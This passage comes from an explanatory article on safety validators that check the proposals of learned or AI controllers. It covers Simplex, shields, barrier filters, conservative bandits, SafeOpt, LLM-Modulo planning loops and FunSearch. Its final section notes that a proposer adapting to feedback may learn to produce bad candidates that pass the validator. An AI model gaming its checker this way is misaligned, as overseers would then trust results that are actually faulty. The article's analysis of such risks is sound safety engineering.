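With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the planes safe but sent them much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer together and take straighter routes. With 15 aircraft, the planes circled as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

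The separation of 1,500.5 feet leaves a margin of only half a foot, which is enough if the simulation is exact, but real aircraft would need more. Computing time could also be a problem. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, and it had to choose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each. The planes took nearly a minute to reach the middle of the circle, so a working system would need faster code or more processors.

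### Shields for learning systems

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. This is risky on a real machine because a program that is still learning will try bad actions. A *shield* is a validator that blocks unsafe actions during training and often afterwards.

In a simple example, a robot uses one unit of battery charge for each square it moves and must never run out away from its charger. The designer marks every state in which the robot is stranded with an empty battery. The shield-building program then marks every state from which all moves lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the unmarked states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as squares to the charger. If the robot is five squares away with six units left, moving one square further would leave it six squares away with five units, so the shield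 blocks that move but lets the robot's control program choose freely among the safe ones.

The program does this calculation once, before training. During operation, the shield only looks up which actions are safe. It can give the learner a list of them before it chooses, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The method assumes that the designer's model of the robot is correct and has a limited number of states. A robot that can be on any of 100 squares with any of 50 levels of charge has 5,000 states, but two such robots together have 25 million. For a car, whose speed and position vary continuously, the designer first has to divide the values into a finite number of groups.

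A program that trains behind a filter can also come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum. In one version, a backup replaced each unrecoverable action, and the program learned from the replacement as if it were its own choice. In the other, the program received a large penalty for the action it had proposed. They tested both without the filter, ending each run at the first unrecoverable action. With one training algorithm, the first version failed in all 1,000 runs and scored 113 on average, while the second never failed and scored 4,604. The first program had never learned what was wrong with its own proposals. With the filter in place it would have stayed safe, but the backup would probably have had to replace many of its actions.

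### Changing an action as little as possible

Simplex replaces a rejected command completely, even if a slightly gentler version would have been safe. A *safety filter* can instead look for the safe command closest to the one proposed.

One kind of filter uses a *control barrier function*, *h*, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The filter accepts a command only if

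d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0,

where *α* is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Far from the edge, *α*(*h*) is large, so the system may approach the edge quickly. Near the edge it has to slow its approach, and at the edge *h* may not fall at all. If the proposed command fails this condition, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the nearest command that passes.

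For the car, *h* can be the gap to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the gap, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate. If *α*(*h*) is a constant *γ* times *h*, the condition limits the acceleration *a* to

*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1).

At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m and *b* = 5, *h* is 60 − 40 = 20 m. If *γ* is 1 per second, the limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. With a gap of 50 m, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s².

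At each step, a *predictive safety filter* plans a series of commands that keeps the car within its limits and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. It picks the series whose first command is closest to the proposed one. Like Black-Box Simplex, it needs a good model and enough time to check a plan, but it can also adjust the proposed command.

The table compares what the three methods would do at 20 m/s when the proposer asks to accelerate at 2 m/s².

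| Gap to obstacle | Simplex | Barrier filter (*γ* = 1) | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | Accelerate at 2 | Accelerate at 2 | Accelerate at 2 |
| 60 m | Accelerate at 2 | Hold speed | Accelerate at 2 |
| 50 m | Brake at 5 | Brake at 2.5 | Hold speed |
| 40 m | Brake at 5 | Brake at 5 | Brake at 5 |

The barrier filter intervenes first, at 68 m, but its braking builds gradually. The predictive filter interferes least at 50 m, but half a second later the gap is 40 m and the car has to brake as hard as it can. Making the smallest change now can therefore require a much larger one soon afterwards.

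The designer can make the barrier filter intervene later by raising *γ*. At *γ* = 2, the filter allows full acceleration until the gap shrinks to 54 m. But the formula assumes that the filter updates continuously. If it updates only every half second, accelerating at a gap of 54 m would leave this car 35 cm short of the room it needs to stop, so the filter would need a larger margin.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable *h*. For the simple rule "the gap must stay above zero", *h* would be the gap itself, and its rate of change would depend on the car's speed but not directly on its acceleration. The condition could then fail with no command able to restore it immediately. Including the braking distance solves this for the car, but finding an equivalent for a complicated machine can be as hard as finding its recoverable region. Mehmood and colleagues point out that an optimization-based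 filter also becomes unsafe if it fails to find a solution during operation. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, shows why making only small changes to a robot's actions can be worth the effort. Researchers elsewhere send it programs to run on its robots, and the staff don't have time to verify every program. Switching to a backup controller whenever two robots came close would spoil the experiments, so the laboratory uses a barrier filter, which prevents collisions while keeping the robots' movements close to those programmed.

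### Sensor errors and wrong models

All these methods depend on knowing the machine's current state. Suppose the car's sensors can be wrong by up to 2 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. The validator then has to use the worst case, in which the car is moving at 20.5 m/s and the obstacle is 2 m closer than measured. This raises the measured distance required to approve the half-second acceleration from 54.4 to 58.7 m.

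For more complicated machines, the validator can calculate every state that the sensor readings allow, and accept a plan only if it is safe starting from all of them. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots, whose positions and speeds make up 28 variables. Each check took about 1.5 milliseconds, or about 2 milliseconds when they allowed for small unpredictable disturbances at every step. But the set of possible positions spreads out as the plan goes on, so long plans need more space around each robot.

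This works only if the designer's limits on the errors are right. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses machines whose behavior changes because of damage. If a damaged wheel greatly increases the friction on a cart, for example, the recoverable region calculated for the undamaged cart may be wrong, and the backup controller may no longer be able to keep the cart inside it. RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behavior departs from the model. The system switches to the backup when this difference becomes too large or when the machine is about to leave the recoverable region.

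The backup in RSimplex has to work even when the machine is damaged, so the designer calculates a region that allows for damage up to a known limit. Wang and colleagues also assume that the sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out commands, such as brakes and motors) do not fail. If the brakes on the car in the example fail completely, switching to a controller that can only brake won't help.

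### When stopping is not safe

A robot in a warehouse can usually stop and wait for help. An airplane can't stop in midair, so its backup controller might fly it in a circle that avoids the ground and other aircraft. Circling is safe only while the plane has fuel, so the guarantee holds only if the validator includes fuel in the state. A spacecraft can move to an orbit where it stays clear of its neighbors without firing its engines.

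In the car example, the backup stops the car to avoid hitting an obstacle ahead, but a sudden stop on a highway could cause a crash from behind. If the specification covers only obstacles ahead, the validator will treat that stop as safe. A better backup might pull onto the shoulder first, but then the validator has to check that the shoulder is clear before every action that relies on this backup.

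Insulin is harder still because a controller can't take back a dose. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically. In an emergency, the controller can only turn off the pump, so the validator has to reject a dose if blood sugar could later fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off.

Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained controller. The backup stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs, but the controller kept learning from its mistakes and did not need the backup in the remaining 9,600. The guarantee covered only low blood sugar. Leaving the pump off for too long would let blood sugar rise, which is also dangerous, so this backup is suitable only for short interruptions.

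Sometimes no single backup action satisfies every limit. A drone might have to climb to avoid the ground while another aircraft is directly above it. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A system that considers all the limits together could find a better maneuver, but it takes longer to develop and costs more.

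### Aircraft

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. By his account, its normal flight controller is a sophisticated program written for that aircraft, and a second, simpler controller uses methods from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the plane within conditions that the second one can handle. Sha considers the second controller simple because engineers understand it well, even though nobody has proved it correct as they might a bubble sort. He gives no measurements of how much safety it adds.

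The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects against mistakes by a human proposer, the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the plane recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

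The system repeatedly predicts the path the plane would follow if it began that recovery maneuver and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. It always uses the same maneuver, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training. The system returns control to the pilot once the plane is clear of the ground.

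Its designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or if a part it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the plane upside down and pull toward the ground. Pilots can interrupt the maneuver, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off.

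This order makes sense because a false rejection can do much more harm than one unnecessary maneuver. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose all its protection. The designers therefore wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have done so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. At 400 knots, a plane covers about 300 meters in that time.

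The 2016 rescue is strong evidence that Auto GCAS can save a plane, but one case can't show how often it acts too late or unnecessarily. The account by Hobbs and colleagues also isn't independent, because Hobbs worked on automatic collision avoidance at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

### Driver assistance in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Carmakers are beginning to combine neural networks with older kinds of software in a similar way. NVIDIA describes the driver-assistance software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as a "dual-stack" design. One set of programs, the end-to-end stack, uses neural networks for most of the driving. A second stack, built with conventional methods, runs in parallel and, according to NVIDIA, provides redundancy and "safety guardrails". On its product page, NVIDIA calls the second stack "safety-certified" and claims that the first can reason about unusual situations.

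NVIDIA's two-stack design resembles Simplex, but the company's announcement and product page don't explain what happens when the stacks disagree. The conventional stack might check every planned movement, take over only in an emergency, or do both. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the car stays in recoverable states or what assumptions about braking and sensor errors are built into the software.

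The announcement also cites the CLA's independent five-star rating from Euro NCAP, a European organization that tests new cars. NVIDIA says the car's collision-avoidance features contributed to the rating. But the rating applies to the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, and does not compare the dual-stack design with either stack alone. The CLA's software is also a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times and remains the final fallback.

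## How much exploration a safety requirement can allow

A validator that relies on recoverable states needs a model that predicts what each action will do. Often no such model exists, and the only way to learn what an action does is to try it. A validator that accepts only actions already known to be safe then blocks the trials that could show other actions to be safe. For example, if a clinic starts with one approved dose and its validator requires evidence that any other dose is safe before allowing it, the clinic will keep giving the approved dose even if a slightly higher one works much better.

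Some exploration does no harm because it takes place inside a computer. A chess program can consider a million bad moves and lose only computing time, so nobody needs to restrict its search for safety. When a system explores by acting, a bad trial can hurt a patient, annoy a customer or break a machine. Statistical tests on data already collected do no new harm, but they can't be used to evaluate an action that nobody has tried.

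A designer can allow some real trials by limiting their total losses, or allow only the trials that earlier results show to be safe.

### A budget for bad trials

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company that earns money from website clicks. The manager wants to try other versions of the home page, but the company can't afford to fall more than 10 percent behind its current revenue at any time. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, in which each decision picks one option and reveals only that option's reward.

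Let *μ*₀ be the baseline's average reward per decision and *α* the fraction that the company can afford to lose. After every decision *t*, the total expected reward so far must be at least

(1 − *α*)*μ*₀*t*.

The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum. Each baseline decision adds *αμ*₀ to it. An untested page might earn nothing, so the validator counts its earnings as zero, and each trial subtracts (1 − *α*)*μ*₀ from the budget. With *α* = 0.1, a baseline decision adds 0.1*μ*₀ and a trial subtracts 0.9*μ*₀, so 10 trials require 90 baseline decisions. If all 10 trials earn nothing, the company has earned 90*μ*₀ from 100 decisions, which is exactly the minimum. With *α* = 0.01, 10 trials would require 990 baseline decisions.

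Good results reduce how much of the budget each further trial uses. Suppose the first ten trials show with high confidence that the new page earns at least half as much as the old one. Those trials now count as 5*μ*₀ instead of zero, and each further trial uses only 0.4*μ*₀ of the budget, so the company can run 12 more immediately. Once the page has proved to earn at least 90 percent of the baseline, trials no longer use any of the budget.

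Wu and colleagues call their algorithm Conservative UCB (upper confidence bound). The proposer picks the option whose confidence interval for reward has the highest upper end. The validator calculates the budget from the lower ends, and if the option fails this check, the algorithm uses the baseline instead. An untested option therefore ranks very high with the proposer, but the validator counts its reward as zero.

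Many companies instead send a fixed share of traffic, such as 10 percent, to a new version for a set period. This also limits the loss to 10 percent, but the share stays the same even when early results are good. Conservative UCB can use the new version more as evidence for it accumulates.

### What the limit costs

The usual measure of an exploring system is its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by choosing the best option every time. Suppose the system makes *n* decisions and has *K* alternatives to the baseline, with rewards scaled so that averages lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

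√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀),

where *L* grows very slowly with *n*. An ordinary bandit algorithm without the limit has only the first term, so the second is the price of the limit. Making four times as many decisions doubles the first term but barely changes the second, so the price matters less and less over a long run. Halving *α* doubles it.

A simpler method would use the baseline until the budget could cover all the losses an ordinary algorithm might make later. Its regret can be larger than the ordinary algorithm's by a factor of about 1/(*αμ*₀), which is 20 if *μ*₀ = 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, and this factor doesn't shrink over time. The limit makes some regret unavoidable, though. Wu and colleagues show that no algorithm that keeps to the limit can guarantee regret below the order of *K*/(*αμ*₀), even if the limit applies only to the final total.

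They also simulated a baseline worth 0.5, one better option worth 0.6 and three worse ones worth 0.4. With *α* = 0.1 and enough decisions, Conservative UCB did almost as well as the algorithm without a limit. A trial of a bad option actually uses 0.05 of the budget, which one baseline decision restores. Before the validator has any data, it has to require nine baseline decisions for the same trial. Most of the early delay therefore comes from the lack of data about the options, since even the bad ones are only slightly worse than the baseline.

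The guarantee covers expected rewards, so bad luck could still push actual revenue below the minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system actually receives. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to cases where the best choice varies, for example from one customer to the next. According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), the system loses less revenue to the limit if it checks the limit less often, but revenue can then fall below the minimum between checks.

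### Expanding a safe region

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that aims to avoid every unsafe trial. The designer sets a minimum score, supplies at least one decision known to meet it, and states how quickly the score can change between similar decisions. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* then uses the results so far to calculate a confidence interval for each possible decision's score.

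Suppose a machine has ten speed settings. Each run gets a score out of 100, and any run that scores below 50 damages the machine. The scores of neighboring settings differ by at most 20 points, and for simplicity the scores are exact. The engineers know only that setting 2 is safe.

| Setting tried | Score | Settings now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 93 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 65 | 1 to 5 |
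| 4 | 80 | 1 to 5 |

The score of 75 at setting 2 means settings 1 and 3 must score at least 55, so both are safe to try. Setting 3 then scores 93, so setting 5 must score at least 53. But setting 5 scores only 65, so setting 6 could score as low as 45, and SafeOpt will not try it.

In this example, setting 6 actually scores 45, while settings 7 to 10 score 60, 75, 90 and 100. SafeOpt never reaches them and settles on setting 3, with a score of 93. It would stop in the same place if setting 6 scored a safe 55, because the engineers still couldn't rule out 45. As Sui and colleagues point out, no algorithm with the same information can establish that decisions beyond this reachable region are safe.

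When measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the score. If the score at setting 2 is 75 give or take 10, the lower end is 65, which guarantees only 45 at setting 3. SafeOpt has to repeat the trial until the uncertainty is at most 5 points.

SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings at the edge of the safe region whose results could enlarge it. It tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval. Setting 5 was worth trying, even though it was unlikely to beat setting 3, because a high score there would have added setting 6 to the safe region. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a method that always tries the most promising safe option. In 10,000 simulated runs, that method sometimes got stuck because it ignored mediocre options at the edge, and SafeOpt found better decisions on average.

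SafeOpt was also tested on real film ratings, with the average rating as the minimum. It very rarely recommended a film that the user had rated below this. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all met the minimum, while the fourth from an algorithm with no safety limit, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. A third test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. The algorithm without a limit soon chose a harmful setting, while SafeOpt safely explored much of the reachable region. Both tests used recorded data, so mistakes put no viewer or animal at risk.

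Newer versions can measure safety separately from performance. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses one of these versions to improve signal quality in a wireless network without letting coverage fall too far.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial in the search is safe. The proof depends on the designer's assumptions. If the engineers had wrongly assumed that neighboring settings differ by at most 10 points, the score of 93 at setting 3 would have implied at least 63 at setting 6, and SafeOpt could have damaged the machine. The confidence intervals must also be wide enough. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) criticizes most algorithms of this kind for using a fixed width, which weakens their guarantees in practice.

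### Crossing an unsafe gap

If harm takes time to develop, the system can start a risky trial and stop it early. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to extend SafeOpt for robots. Its algorithm first explores control policies near one known to be safe. It then learns the positions and speeds from which the safe policies can still prevent a failure. Finally, it tries policies far from those it knows to be safe, and switches to a safe one if the robot is about to leave the states from which it can recover.

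In the machine example, suppose a bad setting takes several minutes to cause damage and a sensor shows the temperature rising. The engineers could then try setting 10 directly, ready to return to setting 3 if the machine got too hot. Baumann and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions GoSafe finds the best safe policy anywhere, with a high probability of avoiding failures, and demonstrated it on a real pendulum. GoSafe wouldn't help with a drug that does its damage as soon as the patient takes it.

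### When to use a budget and when a ban

A loss budget suits losses that are limited in size and that the system can make up later, such as lost clicks. In the example above, the worst a trial could do was earn nothing. If a failed trial could crash the website and lose 50 times the usual reward, it would use up 50.9*μ*₀ of the budget, and the company would need 509 baseline decisions to cover it. If a trial could kill someone, no number of baseline decisions would be enough. A budget also adds up gains and losses across people, but good results for 90 patients don't compensate the 10 harmed by an experiment.

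A ban on unsafe trials is more appropriate when harm is irreversible, even though the system may never find the best option. But SafeOpt's ban holds only with high probability, so the designer still has to choose an acceptable probability of at least one unsafe trial during the search.

Some methods fall in between, such as the one in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), which counts how often a system uses unsafe options and discards those options as quickly as possible. Suppose an option is unsafe if it goes wrong at least 10 percent of the time, and the designer wants at least a 95 percent chance of keeping any option that goes wrong no more than 5 percent of the time. The test adds 0.69 points for each bad result, subtracts 0.05 for each good one, and discards the option when the total reaches 3.

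An option that goes wrong half the time takes about ten trials on average to detect and causes about five bad results. One that goes wrong 10 percent of the time takes between 145 and 180 trials and causes about 15 to 18. The milder danger does more total harm because it takes much longer to detect. This approach makes sense when each bad result is tolerable but an indefinite run of them is not, as with spoiled batches in a factory.

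*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) instead presents an algorithm that targets a chosen rate of unsafe trials. The algorithm becomes more cautious after each unsafe trial and slightly less cautious after each safe one. With a target of 5 percent, 19 safe trials cancel out the effect of one unsafe trial.

### Staged release and rollback

Designers can also make a trial less harmful or easier to reverse. In a *staged release*, a new version first handles a small share of cases, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the system *rolls back* to the old version. Engineers often call the first stage a *canary*, after the birds that miners once used to detect gas.

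Suppose a website handles 100,000 requests a day, and a new version fails on all of them. If the new version receives only 1 percent of the traffic and the engineers notice after a day, 1,000 requests have failed instead of 100,000. Rare failures take longer to find with so little traffic. If the new version fails on one request in 10,000, the engineers have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure in the first day, and they would have to wait 30 days for a 95 percent chance.

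Rolling back restores the program but may not undo everything the new version did. It can't recall an email or recover money that has left the bank. The designer can sometimes prevent this problem by delaying the final step, for example by holding payments from the new version for a day. Otherwise, the validator should treat those actions as irreversible even during a staged release.

### Conservative search over agent designs

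*Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) combines exploration by simulation with a staged release. Its method, CMAS, repeatedly redesigns a team of AI agents that manages a simulated investment portfolio. A language model proposes changes, such as adding an agent that looks for rare but severe risks. Each month, the validator compares eight candidates with the current design by replaying the same 26 weeks with each. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each candidate's average improvement, and accepts the best candidate only if the result exceeds 0.02. In one example, a candidate with an improvement of 0.045 and a penalty of 0.019 passed with a result of 0.026. The new design then goes through a simulated canary stage and is rolled back if losses grow too large.

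Alzahrani ran CMAS on 96 simulated market histories. Compared with the strongest rival method, it reduced regret from 0.116 to 0.104 and raised a measure of overall performance from 0.44 to 0.48. Its search used the most tokens (the units of text that language models process), though two rival methods needed more processor time. In a separate comparison, Alzahrani changed only the proposer.

| Proposer | Performance | False acceptances, as a share of all decisions |
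|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.38 | 3.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 0.42 | 3.3% |
| Strongest rival method | 0.45 | 3.5% |
| CMAS's language model | 0.48 | 3.4% |

A better proposer improved the results while the rate of false acceptances hardly changed. A false acceptance here means accepting a new design whose true improvement was 0.02 or less, so most of them did little harm. Only 0.4 percent of decisions resulted in adopting a design that was worse on the validator's measure. But that measure left out some kinds of risk, and when Alzahrani included them, the figure was 1.2 percent.

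The 3.4 percent is also a share of all decisions, including the 42 percent that kept the current design. Of the new designs that CMAS accepted, 5.9 percent were false acceptances. By Alzahrani's approximate counts, 72 false acceptances occurred in 11 of the 96 histories, an average of six or seven each. Each history had about 22 decisions, so about 30 percent of the decisions in those 11 were false acceptances. If the errors had been independent, about half of the histories would have had at least one. A low average error rate therefore gives little reassurance to someone who runs a single system for a long time.

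Alzahrani designed both the method and the simulator, and rebuilt the rival methods. A test on real market data covered only 18 periods, too few to show which method was better. CMAS has never run live, and even its canary stage and rollback were simulated. In one history, the validator rejected a good design that missed the threshold by 0.002. In another, it accepted a new design just before market conditions changed, and the simulated portfolio fell 1.2 percent before the rollback restored the old design.

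## Proposers that learn from rejections

A proposer that tries again after a rejection can use what the validator found wrong. Good feedback can greatly shorten the search, but it can also make the validator less reliable, because the proposer may learn to produce bad candidates that pass.

### What a validator can return

Suppose a program draws up a week's rota for the nurses on a hospital ward. The specification requires a nurse on every shift, even if any one nurse falls ill. When the validator rejects a rota, it can return more or less detail about why.

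| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Rejected |
| Error list | Tuesday night has no nurse, and Ana has two shifts at once on Friday |
| Counterexample | If Ben falls ill on Thursday, the evening shift has no nurse |
| Conflict | Ana's leave, Ben's training and Cara's day off cannot all fall on Saturday |

The conflict rules out every rota that contains those three choices, while a bare verdict rules out only one.

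In *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring*, Ibrahim (2026) tested error lists in a system that chooses features for new software from a fixed catalog. A language model proposes the features, and a validator, which is an ordinary program, checks them against rules, such as a requirement to use exactly one of two databases. If the model breaks a rule, it gets a list of errors and tries again. When a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was run on 37 project descriptions, the validator rejected 56 proposals, and 35 of the final specifications broke no rules. The checks took less than 0.4 percent of the running time.

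The system issued the other two specifications even though the corrections had failed, leaving six errors across the two. A fallback, such as sending the case to an analyst, would have stopped these specifications from going out.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* is a standard way to build a program, formula or controller from its own failures:

1. The proposer finds a candidate that works on every example stored so far.
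2. The validator searches for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification.
3. If there is no such input, the system returns the candidate.
4. Otherwise, the system stores the input as a new example and goes back to step 1.

Suppose the task is to find the least whole number *c* for which *cx* ≥ *x*² for every whole number *x* from 0 to 7. The proposer starts at *c* = 0 and always offers the smallest *c* that works on the stored examples. At *c* = 0, every *x* from 1 to 7 fails. If the validator returns the smallest failing *x*, which is 1, the proposer moves to *c* = 1. That fails at *x* = 2, so the proposer moves to *c* = 2, and so on. The validator rejects 0 through 6 before it accepts 7.

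If the validator returns the largest failing *x* instead, the first counterexample is 7. The proposer needs 7*c* ≥ 49, so it moves to *c* = 7, and the search ends after one rejection. Both searches return the least possible *c*, because the proposer never skips a value that the stored examples allow. But the smallest counterexamples help no more than bare verdicts would, since a proposer that added 1 after each rejection would also need seven rejections.

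Fewer rejections don't always make the search faster, because a more useful counterexample can take longer to find. Jha and Seshia (2014) point out in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that a validator needs optimization tools to find the smallest counterexample under a given ordering, while simpler tools can find an arbitrary one.

The loop always ends if the number of candidates is finite, because each counterexample rules out at least the candidate that just failed. It may run forever if there are infinitely many. In the example, if *x* had no upper limit, no *c* would work, and the proposer would keep raising *c*.

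Jha and Seshia asked whether better counterexamples would let the loop solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. They prove that always returning the smallest counterexample doesn't change which problems the loop can solve, though it may affect the speed. They also considered counterexamples that must be smaller than some correct example the proposer has already seen. With this restriction, the loop can solve some problems that it can't solve with arbitrary counterexamples, but it can no longer solve some others.

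### LLM-Modulo

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and co-authors proposed a similar loop for language models, called LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models can't reliably plan or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting plausible ones. In their design, a model proposes a plan and external checkers return criticisms until a plan passes or the attempts run out, so the guarantee that an accepted plan is correct comes entirely from the checkers.

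Only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked without help. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans step by step, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of tasks in Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, and 70 percent in a delivery problem. When the researchers replaced the names in the blocks problem with meaningless ones, GPT-4 solved only about 10 percent even with feedback, because it rarely suggested anything close to a working plan.

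Newer models plan far better without help than older ones did. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new tasks from eight types of planning problem, without tools or feedback. Older Blocksworld tests used at most five blocks, while these used up to 477. VAL checked the finished plans.

| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with meaningless names |
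|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

These results overturn the claim that language models can't plan, but the models' plans still need checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 tasks. It solved all 45 tasks of one type but only 16 of 45 of another, where a conventional planner solved 34. Without VAL or a similar checker, a user would have no guarantee that a particular plan worked.

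The best model can now solve tasks even when the names are meaningless. In four of the eight types, though, it recognized the underlying problem from its structure, so familiarity may have helped. The language models also need large clusters of graphics processors, while the conventional planners typically solve a task in seconds on one processor core.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) also pair a language model with an automatic checker, but the checker returns a score. The user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, which runs each proposed program and scores its output. The system shows the language model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. It discards programs that crash or give invalid output and adds the others, with their scores, to its collection, which improves over many rounds.

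FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points a certain kind of grid can hold without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496. The evaluator can check such a set exactly.

AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and can rewrite longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time.

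It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. A simulator evaluated the rule, and a simulator can be wrong in ways that an exact check of a set of points can't, so Google's measurements after deployment matter more than the simulated score.

### Storing only proven conflicts

When a plan fails at its last step, the mistake may lie much earlier. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that goes back to the decision responsible. The proposer makes one decision at a time, and the checker returns *pass*, *fail* or *unknown*. With each *fail*, the checker also returns a conflict, a set of decisions that cannot all appear in a valid solution. The search jumps back to the most recent decision in the conflict and changes it. It also stores the conflict so it can skip later candidates that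 contain the same combination without checking them.

In the 24 game, a player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 1, 3, 4 and 6, suppose a model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, then adds the remaining numbers and gets 14. Changing the later steps won't help, because no combination of 4, 4 and 6 makes 24. The checker can prove this by trying them all, so it returns the first step as the conflict. The search goes straight back to the beginning and can then find 6/(1 − 3/4) = 24.

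CORE stores a conflict only if the checker has proved it. A language model's guess about what went wrong can guide the search, but storing a wrong guess could permanently rule out every valid solution. The *unknown* answer exists for the same reason. If an unfinished program fails a test, for example, the missing part might still fix it, so the search keeps the program and leaves the decision to a final check.

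Song and colleagues prove that the search never discards a valid solution and eventually finds one if any exists. The proof assumes a finite number of possible solutions, an exact final check and unlimited computing. It also assumes that the proposer eventually offers every permitted option and that the checker never rejects the beginning of a valid solution. Their experiments with language models had limits, including 32 checks per problem, so those searches could miss a solution.

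They first tested the method on 2,000 puzzles in which connected points must have different colors. On puzzles with 30 points, it needed a median of 134.5 checks, while a search that always goes back one step needed 223.5. On puzzles with 18 points, where searches rarely had to go back, the medians were 31 and 32.

They then tested CORE with two small language models on five kinds of task, including math, programming and Blocksworld. With Qwen2.5-7B, CORE solved 75.9 percent of problems on average, using 10.9 checks per problem. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved 72.5 percent with 18.6 checks. With Qwen3-8B, CORE solved 84.2 percent and Tree of Thoughts 81.8 percent. Song and colleagues have not yet measured how long CORE takes in practice, and proving conflicts adds work that the number of checks doesn't fully reflect.

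### How feedback weakens a validator

The earlier formula for precision used the share of good candidates, *p*, and the validator's true- and false-acceptance rates, *t* and *f*. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes the same relation in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted candidate is good = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*.

With *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, acceptance raises the odds from 3:7 to about 7.7:1, which is equivalent to the 88.5 percent probability found earlier. Aksu's proof assumes that the validator's errors are independent of the proposer's, but a proposer that adapts to verdicts can violate this assumption.

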